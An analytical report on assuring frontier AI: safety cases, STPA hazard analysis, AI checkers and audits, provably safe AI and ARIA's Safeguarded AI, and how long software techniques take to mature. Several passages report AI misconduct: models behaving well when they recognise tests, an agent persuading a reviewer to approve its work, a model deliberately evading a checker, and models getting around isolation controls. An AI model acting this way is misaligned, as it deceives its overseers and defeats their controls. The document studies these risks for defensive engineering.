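Interest in safety cases for AI grew quickly in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Researchers at the institute then published templates and sketches, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

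In 2025 Google DeepMind published part of a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not want. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used it in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) to study a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Such a company would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in the safety case for its own products, but they found that developers do not currently make these available.

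OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges that it has not reached this standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and sets out initial guidelines for training runs. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, an employee who did not write the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. The dissenting report does the same job as defeaters, though its writer works for the company whose argument it criticizes.

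The closest thing to a safety case for models in use is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) makes eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models and of adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Taken separately, these lines of evidence lead it to conclude only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

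As with separately written programs, these four kinds of evidence add less if they tend to miss the same problems. Suppose each would miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. All four would miss it one time in 625 if they failed independently, but up to one time in five if they shared a blind spot, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

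No developer appears to have published a full safety case for a deployed general-purpose model. Work on these safety cases has so far been largely voluntary, whereas British oil companies had to satisfy a regulator or stop production.

### Why the borrowed method fits badly

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers took the name and basic idea of the safety case but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case during design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. In most AI safety cases, researchers argue after training that the model has not shown dangerous behaviour. A successful test flight is only part of the evidence that an aircraft engine is safe, because its safety comes from decisions engineers made throughout its development.

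They also object to a definition of catastrophe that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, because a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard before the damage reaches that level. They criticise a published template for supporting a claim of "no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. The connecting argument is also the weakest part of the weapon example.

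Their alternative starts from hazards. A developer tries to remove each hazard, then reduces the risk from those that are left and records who accepts the remaining risk. For example, dangerous biology information is too widespread in the training data to remove completely. The developer can add guardrails and train the model to refuse certain requests, and a named person must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

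It is hard to decide when to stop reducing risk. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator may stop when reducing them further would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues think this principle helps even where the possible harm is the end of humanity. But if the harm has no limit, almost any expense is justified to make it less likely, so the principle doesn't show any obvious point at which to stop. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI also lacks the industry standards from which other engineers derive their safety requirements.

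In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put more of the blame on the traditional method, which assumes that engineers know what a system should do and can stop it from changing after approval. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a supplier may change a model without telling the companies that build on it. Testers often have no correct answers to compare with the model's output. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for such problems. One is for arguing that a system adds no risk compared with the people or software it replaces, though often nobody has formally assessed their risks either.

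These criticisms are compatible. Developers could already start hazard analysis during design, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, but neither that nor a better template would provide the missing evidence about what a model can do.

AI can also write a convincing safety case that nobody understands. Barrett and colleagues would therefore require the person who approves a system to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

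### STPA: looking for hazards between the parts

A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody has identified. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to look for hazards. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a systematic way to do this. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, wrote its handbook with John Thomas.

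Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and management as well as software. For every control action they ask how it could be unsafe in each of four ways. With the action "lock the train doors", the answers might be:

- The interlock does not lock the doors, and the train moves off.
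- It locks them when passengers need to escape from a fire.
- It locks them too late, after the train has started.
- It releases them too soon, before the train has stopped.

Finally, the analysts work out why each failure might happen. In STPA, they look for broken parts and for combinations of parts that can cause harm even when each part works as designed, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

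Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI research agent inside an AI company. Mylius found technical causes of failure, such as a software bug that no check would reveal, and human ones, such as the agent persuading a reviewer to approve its work. Mylius also found that competitive pressure might lead staff to delay shutting the agent down, and that security staff might lack the authority to overrule research managers. Testing the model alone would not reveal either of these problems.

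The study shows that STPA can find causes that a safety case should address, but not that it finds more than other methods would. The original sketch was not meant to be complete, Mylius followed only one of 18 hazards through to its causes, and nobody ran a workshop on the same problem for comparison. STPA also does not estimate how likely each failure is. There is some evidence that it can be done without much staff time. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

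### Bloomfield and Rushby: assure the system, not the model

In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements cover the hazards. They then specify how the system works, build and verify it, and complete the safety case. The opacity of machine learning makes specification and verification difficult. A general-purpose model makes the five earlier steps difficult too, because its developer does not know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute failures of modern aircraft to inadequate safety requirements, which are produced in those earlier steps, and none to verification.

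Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, conclude that engineers should treat a model as an untrusted black box that may produce a wrong output at any time, and build the rest of the system so that a single wrong output cannot cause an accident. How hard this is depends on how much of the system is AI. The table uses their spectrum, from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything".

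| Role of AI | Example | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A self-driving car | Conventional engineering, plus a guard that checks the AI while it runs |
| A part built for one purpose | A logistics system | The purpose shows which harms matter and how much protection the system needs |
| Most of the system, with a thin layer of software around it | A tax adviser built on a language model | Outside checks, which probably need more AI |
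| Everything | An agent that writes software or handles correspondence | Outside checks, but often without a clear definition of a correct result |

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think further training can replace outside checks, because a language model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare, and developers will not find and correct them all. They call aligning such opaque models "an intractable problem" and want people to stop trying.

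Their approach works well for the entries at the top of the table, such as the conventional program that brakes a driverless car when its laser detects an obstacle. It also works for some tasks that AI does alone, such as writing mathematical proofs, which a small proof checker can verify.

### When the checker is also AI

Suppose an agent answers a million customer complaints a day for a large company. A conventional guard can block refunds above a fixed amount, but it cannot detect when a polite letter misleads a customer about their legal rights. People cannot read a million letters a day, so the company needs a second AI model to check them.

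Suppose a model writes a million letters a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and a second model that checks them misses 1 percent of the harmful ones. Ten harmful letters a day would get through. But the two models may have learned the same mistaken rule from similar training data. If that rule caused a fifth of the harmful letters, the checker would miss those, and about 200 a day would get through for that reason alone. If the checker also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the good letters, people would have to review nearly 10,000 of them a day.

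Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and "demonstrably more reliable". Testers would have to demonstrate this without a specification of what makes a letter harmful. Even if experts could agree on each case, the 3/T rule means the checker would have to catch 3,000 harmful letters in a row to show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Testers would have to read about three million of the agent's real letters to find that many harmful ones. They could invent harmful letters instead, but these might differ from the ones the agent writes.

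If the outer system cannot check everything, safety depends partly on how often the model does something harmful, which is the main argument for working on the model as well. Training that made harmful letters ten times rarer would reduce the number that got through, even with the same checker. If a model deliberately tried to get past the checker, the miss rate that testers had measured on ordinary mistakes would no longer apply.

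AI companies rely on both kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines alignment with isolation, blocking and monitoring. Anthropic rates its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive, unnoticed misalignment, so its case relies heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. The outer layers can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal tests, the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them.

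Bloomfield and Rushby are right that nobody can yet show how well aligned a model is, so a safety case should not depend mainly on a claim that the model is well aligned. Developers should still work on alignment, because it can make a model safer even if nobody can measure the improvement. Likewise, the two researchers wrote in 2024 that adding a second, different component probably makes a system much safer, even though engineers cannot say by how much.

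In their 2025 paper, they also judged artificial general intelligence to be far off because "current technology is a long way from delivering" real intelligence. They considered the focus on existential risk a distraction and expected the urgent harms to come from systems "only a little more powerful" than those of the time. AI has advanced much further than that. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was proved with AI. Agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The case for outside checks does not depend on their forecast, but better agents make it harder to find a checker more reliable than the agent.

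### Auditing the whole company

A model can do harm inside the company that built it, even if the company never releases it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent auditors examine an AI developer's whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety.

They define four levels of assurance, which describe how far an auditor can go beyond the company's own account, unlike aviation's levels A to E. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and examine more of the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or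 organisationally feasible.

An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. They would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

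Keeping auditors independent is also difficult. An outside auditor who depends on an AI company's fees could face the kind of pressure that some Boeing employees reported when they did checks for the regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose alternative ways to pay auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body that audits the auditors. Independence matters more as audits become compulsory, which they will for large developers in Illinois from 2028.

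## The proposal to give AI mathematical safety guarantees

Safety cases for general-purpose models rely mainly on tests and judgement. Some researchers want developers to provide much stronger evidence, a proof that an AI system will keep the risk of harm below a stated limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the fullest version of this proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Christian Szegedy, who reported the first adversarial examples.

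The researchers think tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The researchers hope theory can make AI safer, as it did bridges. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

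### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of failure.

A proof about a neural network alone needs no world model, because it concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Whether an output harms anyone depends on its effects in the world, so a proof about harm must also include a model of those effects.

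Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No measured assurance |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | People judge the system by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine learning generates models of cause and effect, and people check that it gives enough weight to known scientific ones | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
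| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have checked completely | Formal rules, written by hand, for a few simple properties | Random tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks define some concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have checked | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
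| 6 | | Formal rules, written by hand, for broad safety properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every situation | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on how much the search has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

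A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Formal proofs do not have to reach level 10, because a proof checker can check them instead of human readers. A high level for one part cannot make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 world model would show only how the AI behaves inside a simulator that nobody understands.

### A worked example: balancing a power grid

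*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggests matching supply and demand on a power grid as one application. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls too far, people lose power. AI could respond to the first signs of a blackout in milliseconds (AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*), but it could also fail in a situation nobody had foreseen.

Suppose a neural network controls a large battery on a small grid and sets its output once a second. A simple version of the three parts might be:

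- **World model:** each megawatt of surplus or shortage changes the frequency by 0.01 hertz in a second, and demand can change unexpectedly by up to 10 megawatts in that time.
- **Specification:** the frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
- **Verifier:** a program checks each action before the battery carries it out. If the action could break the specification, a simple backup controller takes over.

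The backup controller always steers the frequency toward 50 hertz, and the battery can create a surplus or shortage of 50 megawatts. The backup can therefore bring the frequency from anywhere in the permitted range to within 0.1 hertz of 50 in one second.

Suppose the frequency is 49.8 and the network proposes running 15 megawatts short for a second to save money. The frequency should fall to 49.65, or to 49.55 if demand also rises by 10 megawatts. Both values are acceptable, so the verifier allows the action. If the frequency falls to 49.55 and the network then proposes running 5 megawatts short, the worst case is 49.4, so the verifier blocks the action and the backup takes over.

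The proof is short. The grid's frequency starts within the limits. If it is within them at the start of any second, it will be within them at the end, because the verifier allows only actions that keep it there and the backup can always provide one. The frequency therefore never leaves the range, whatever the network proposes. This is an invariant, like the rule that kept two trains out of one block on line 14, and it can be proved without analysing the network. Dalrymple describes a design of this kind, in which the backup also takes over if the verifier runs out of time.

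The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If two power stations failed in the same second, the grid could lose far more than 10 megawatts. Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of harm to one in 10,000. To show that the chance of breaking the 10-megawatt assumption is that low in any year, engineers would need about 30,000 years of records without an exception, by the 3/T rule. They could instead argue from physical facts, such as the size of the largest power station, but they might overlook something.

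Dalrymple's specification also counts people as harmed by the AI only if they would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents it did not cause. But if an AI controlling the grid did nothing, the grid would black out anyway, so an AI that caused a blackout would still meet the specification. Engineers would do better to compare the AI with the controller it replaced.

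### People in the model

The grid example handles human behavior in a way that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The model allows any change in demand up to 10 megawatts, and the proof covers every such change, so nobody has to predict what each household will do. This works when people can affect the outcome in only a few ways. But someone who asks a chatbot about chemistry might do almost anything with the answer, and a model that allowed for every possibility would class nearly all useful answers as unsafe.

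Some critics think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

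### Tegmark and Omohundro's bolder proposal

Two of the researchers, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already gone further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. The check would be built into hardware. Graphics processors would run only AI programs that came with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without one. A terrorist group that used AI to design a virus would have to get past the checks on every one of these machines. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but people would control the specifications, and AI would not write the proof checker.

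Most of these programs would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then turn them into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, by which point it could be too late. They hope that a separate AI could extract the knowledge by studying the network from outside.

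Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that only mathematical guarantees will work. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every system satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to violate it.

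The lack of a proof does not show that a system is unsafe, because a proof may exist but be too long to find. Checking every possible input is one kind of proof, and it would have been impossibly slow even for the Pentium's division circuit. The theorem also applies only to the system the axioms describe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

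### What ARIA set out to build

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the plan in early 2024. The programme would build a "gatekeeper". AI would help experts write the world model and the specification, then search for a proof that another AI system is safe. People would deploy that system only after a small, trusted program had checked the proof.

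Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The AI would have to be better and more robust than existing methods. He hoped success would persuade rival developers to use their most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. By his rough calculation, they might agree if the wait was shorter than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI.

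The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. About halfway through, ARIA changed much of it.

| | Plan in 2024 | Plan in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | One of three areas of work | Expanded, with £18 million moved from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids, and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
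| Wider aim | International agreement to use gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and failures |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first change. AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, his successor as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

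In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. ARIA then invited teams to build verified components or attack them, with applications due July 1, 2026. ARIA cites as a precedent the DARPA project that put the seL4 kernel on a helicopter.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulties in modelling the physical world. But the changes concentrate the work on software, whose rules people can write down completely. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices later.

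The teams have reported few numbers so far. ARIA expected to fund 10 to 16 theory projects, with up to £3.5 million in the first year, according to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA now lists 22 and marks seven of them as closed. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. An Oxford project on power grids, *ARIA SAGEflex*, set out to develop test problems. It cites an estimate that more flexible use of electricity could save $270 billion on strengthening networks worldwide by 2040.

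None of this shows that a controller with a proof can compete with an ordinary one, which was the programme's original question. The answer may have to come from elsewhere, because ARIA has dropped the planned second phase of the physical applications, though it may extend a few of the existing projects.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that these proposals will not produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

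He first argues that proofs apply to symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that people could write in symbols. Engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but they did not prove that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of it.

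Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity. Engineers have more practical models of fluids, materials and circuits that are consistent with it. He may be right about the laws, but engineers also have to be able to calculate with them. They still depend on measurements to predict how water freezes under pressure, and the human body is far more complicated.

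Dickson next objects that nobody could collect the data such a calculation would need. To predict what a new virus will do, a simulation would have to start with an accurate description of a human body. Researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes. The computing would be just as difficult. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

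Omohundro's best reply is that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but programmers can write programs that are easy to prove things about. The engineers of line 14 did this. The grid example takes the same approach, using a simple verifier and a backup so that nobody needs to understand the network. This reply is strong for machines but does not help with viruses, because nobody can redesign the human body to make its reactions provable.

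Dickson also points to the lack of simpler examples. A drone with a proof that it could not hurt anyone, or a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it could not make smallpox, would be very valuable, so somebody would probably have produced one if such proofs were practical. Omohundro accepts that this is some evidence of difficulty, but thinks people have avoided proofs because they take so much work. He expects AI to make them much easier to produce at the same time as more capable attackers make them necessary.

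Making proofs easy to produce would remove a major obstacle for software, but it would help much less in biology, where people lack the model and the specification. Dickson makes this distinction and doubts that AI will help much with modelling until it is far more capable than human experts.

Dickson's objections are fair against two of the proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues described an AI agent that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use was below a limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro wanted biochemical designs to be "provably safe for humans". A commenter on Dickson's post accused him of attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens.

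### Hatfield-Dodds on the limits of proof

Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, develops verification tools himself. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million programmers use, and Dalrymple and colleagues thanked him for his comments on their paper. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers claim too much for it.

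He argues that even a small language model is far too large for current tools to verify, and that ignoring rounding to simplify the problem would make the conclusions irrelevant. This is a good objection to proving things about the model itself, but it is weaker against the grid design, in which the verifier checks each action and treats the network as a black box.

He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather engineers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In the grid example, the problem does move, mostly into the assumption about 10 megawatts. But this is progress, because a regulator can challenge that number and a program can raise an alarm whenever demand changes by more than that. Nobody has found a similar number for a chatbot's effect on its users.

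Finally, he argues against using AI to write verified software as a substitute for building general AI. He expects ordinary code to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A user can also easily turn an AI that only gives advice into one that acts, by asking it what to do next and connecting its answers to a robot. This is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan works only if all makers of powerful hardware refuse to run unproved programs. Ammann's doubts about international agreement make that look even less likely.

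### Where guarantees are realistic

The objections are strongest where safety depends on human bodies or on what people decide to do. Nobody has a model that predicts whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful or how readers will use a chatbot's answer, and "harm" has no agreed formal definition. A better proof tool would not supply the missing models or definition, so strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach for now.

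Formally verified software is the most realistic use of the proposal. People can write down a specification for a firewall, and seL4 is a working precedent. But proving that a program cannot harm anything else is harder than proving that it resists attack, because it requires a model of every system the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs, rather than only the program and its inputs.

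Industrial controllers can also have useful guarantees if engineers can state the safe limits and measure the important quantities, as they can on a power grid. The guarantee still depends on the world model, just as line 14's proof depended on its sensors and track data.

Verifying the DNA machine becomes manageable if its specification is a list of known pathogen sequences. Its software could compare every order with the list and refuse any that matched. Programmers could prove that it never missed an exact match, but the proof would not cover a virus missing from the list, or one that somebody had altered slightly without making it harmless.

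Hardware limits are harder to judge. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that work only in certain places, stop working after a set time or can be switched off remotely. These rules are simple enough to specify, but a chip's owner can open it. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that erase the chip's secret keys when they detect tampering, but an attacker could use those sensors to disable the chip. Buyers and inspectors would also need to know that the chip matches the design in the proof. Dickson thinks checking this would take intensive and continuous physical inspection, and Ammann lists it among the programme's open problems.

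## How long earlier techniques took to mature, and whether AI shortens the wait

Specialists can already prove useful properties of a firewall or a simple controller, but most engineers cannot. Software ideas take 15 to 20 years to get from research to popular use, according to Mary Shaw's slides *What makes good research in software engineering?* Shaw took that figure from Redwine and Riddle's conference paper *Software Technology Maturation* (1985).

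Samuel Redwine worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, and William Riddle worked at a software company. Locklear's *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (2019), a thesis about their paper's influence, explains that when the paper was written, new software techniques were reaching the market too slowly for the Defense Department's large and complex systems.

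### Six phases and an average of 17 years

Redwine and Riddle gathered case studies of techniques from the 1960s and 1970s. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) lists 17 of them. They include whole fields, such as formal verification and compiler construction, as well as single ideas, an Air Force regulation, and products such as Unix. Redwine and Riddle divided the life of each into six phases.

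| Phase | What people do | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Investigate ideas and frame the questions | Somebody states the problem clearly or has the key idea |
| 2. Concept formulation | Circulate ideas and solve parts of the problem | A paper or demonstration presents a clear solution |
| 3. Development and extension | Try the technique out and generalise it | A usable version is available |
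| 4. Internal enhancement | Apply it to real problems and write training material | People outside the original group start to use it |
| 5. External enhancement | Do the same in a wider community | There is substantial evidence that the technique is worth using |
| 6. Popularisation | Sell it, support it and spread it | No fixed end, but the milestones are use by 40 and then 70 percent of the community |

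The techniques took between 11 and 23 years to go from concept formulation to being ready for popularisation, with an average of 17. On average, 7.5 years passed between a technique's development and its wide availability, which leaves roughly 9.5 years for the earlier work.

### Where the clock stops

After 17 years, an average technique was ready for companies to sell and support, but most practitioners were not yet using it. The 40 and 70 percent milestones came later. Pfleeger describes Everett Rogers's account of how innovations spread, in which the first 16 percent of users are adventurous or like to be early. The next 34 percent wait until a technique has worked for others, and the 34 percent after them are sceptics who may need pressure from competitors or colleagues. A technique must therefore convince some cautious people to reach 40 percent, and some sceptics as well to reach 70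 percent.

Formal verification shows how long the rest of the process can take. Redwine and Riddle put formal verification in phase 5 in 1985, 18 years after Floyd's paper. Thirteen years later, formally verified software was controlling driverless trains in Paris. But in December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that few industrial engineers use formal methods, even among those who build aircraft and medical devices (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

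### How far to trust the average

Pfleeger criticises Redwine and Riddle for not defining "technology" precisely. A regulation and an operating system mature differently, so the average of their times describes neither very well. The starting point is also uncertain, because Pfleeger and Shaw both count from concept formulation, while Locklear describes the 23-year case as running from basic research.

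Redwine and Riddle also studied few cases. Locklear reports that they thought they had too few to say what was normal, and that they considered it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timetable from those of others. People who use the 17-year figure in forecasts usually omit that warning.

The most serious problem is a bias towards success. Locklear gives the 1985 phase of 14 of the technologies, and only six of those had reached popularisation. Only techniques that have finished maturing have a full maturation time, so the average is more likely to leave out slow ones. An expert in each field prepared the case study, and experts were unlikely to prepare one for a technique that everybody had abandoned.

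Suppose the range of 11 to 23 years comes from those six technologies, and a new technique resembles them. If all seven are equally likely to be the slowest or the fastest to mature, the new one has a one in seven chance of taking more than 23 years and the same chance of taking less than 11. Even on these generous assumptions, the range would miss the true figure about 29 percent of the time.

### Later tests of the 15 to 20 years

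*The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (Shaw and Clements, 2006) applied the six phases to the study of how to divide large programs into parts and connect them. It concluded that the field had followed the model "pretty much right on schedule". By its dates, basic research began in 1985, concept formulation in 1992 and popularisation in 2000. Popularisation therefore began 15 years after basic research but only eight years after concept formulation, and eight years would be faster than any of the 1985 cases.

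The researchers also set aside foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s. If we counted from one such contribution, David Parnas's observation in 1974 that a program has many structures serving different purposes, the field would have taken 26 years to mature. The same history therefore supports estimates of 8, 15 or 26 years, and the researchers were judging a field they had helped to create.

The Impact Project, a series of studies by software engineering researchers, worked backwards from products in wide use. Wolf's *Does Software Engineering Research have Impact on Software Engineering Practice?* reports that the project found a gap of 15 to 20 years between the first publication of an idea and its wide availability for middleware, which connects programs on different computers. This agrees with the 1985 figure but has the same bias, because the studies leave out ideas that never became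 products.

*Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) comes closer to covering the missing failures. It reports a survey of researchers who wrote highly cited and prize-winning papers, about a quarter of whom replied. Some of the research had never spread far because money ran out or because the solution cost more than it was worth. The sample is still limited to work that other researchers admired.

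Locklear found ten papers that applied the phases to newer subjects. One on the architecture of robot software suggests about 20 years to maturity. Another, from 2013, described the architecture of systems built from other systems as maturing rather slowly after about 14 years. Of the 76 papers Locklear could evaluate, 63 agreed with Redwine and Riddle and 12 did not, but most only cited the study without testing it.

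The figure of 15 to 20 years is reasonable for software techniques that succeeded, but it is little help in estimating the chance that a technique will succeed at all. Safety-critical uses may also take longer. Program proof took 31 years to get from Floyd's paper to the Paris Métro, and driverless cars took 34 years from the first research vans to rides for the general public.

### Neural-network verification: 2034, or some other year

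Katz and colleagues verified properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Adding 17 years gives 2034, with a range of 2028 to 2040. These dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast, for the reasons Redwine and Riddle gave.

The starting date is debatable. In their scheme, concept formulation begins when somebody states the problem clearly and ends with a paper that presents a clear solution. The 2017 paper presented one, but the phase arguably began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples. Other parts of machine-learning assurance started later.

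| Starting point | After 11 years | After 17 years | After 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: adversarial examples | 2024 | 2030 | 2036 |
| 2017: first proofs about ACAS Xu | 2028 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 2019: standard form of randomized smoothing | 2030 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 2024: the "guaranteed safe AI" proposal | 2035 | 2041 | 2047 |

The answer depends even more on what counts as mature. For small networks whose inputs are distances and speeds, the tools are already good. Researchers have held a yearly competition between usable tools since 2020, and adding the average of 7.5 years from development to wide availability to that date gives 2027 or 2028. If "mature" means that a regulator has accepted a proof and a vehicle depends on it, the 31 years that program proof took would be a better guide, and counting from 2017 gives 2048.

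Proving that a network recognises pedestrians correctly is still a basic research problem, because there is no specification to prove it against. There may therefore be no date from which to start counting the years to maturity. A tool that proves robustness could be mature in 2034 while this problem remained in basic research.

Redwine and Riddle also noticed that broad fields mature slowly because their parts have to mature first, and that rules for using a technique can't be settled until the technique is. Machine-learning assurance is a broad field that needs both new techniques and rules for using them. The committee drafting ED-324, the aviation standard for learned components, is writing rules while much of the underlying science is unfinished, which may be one reason for its slow progress.

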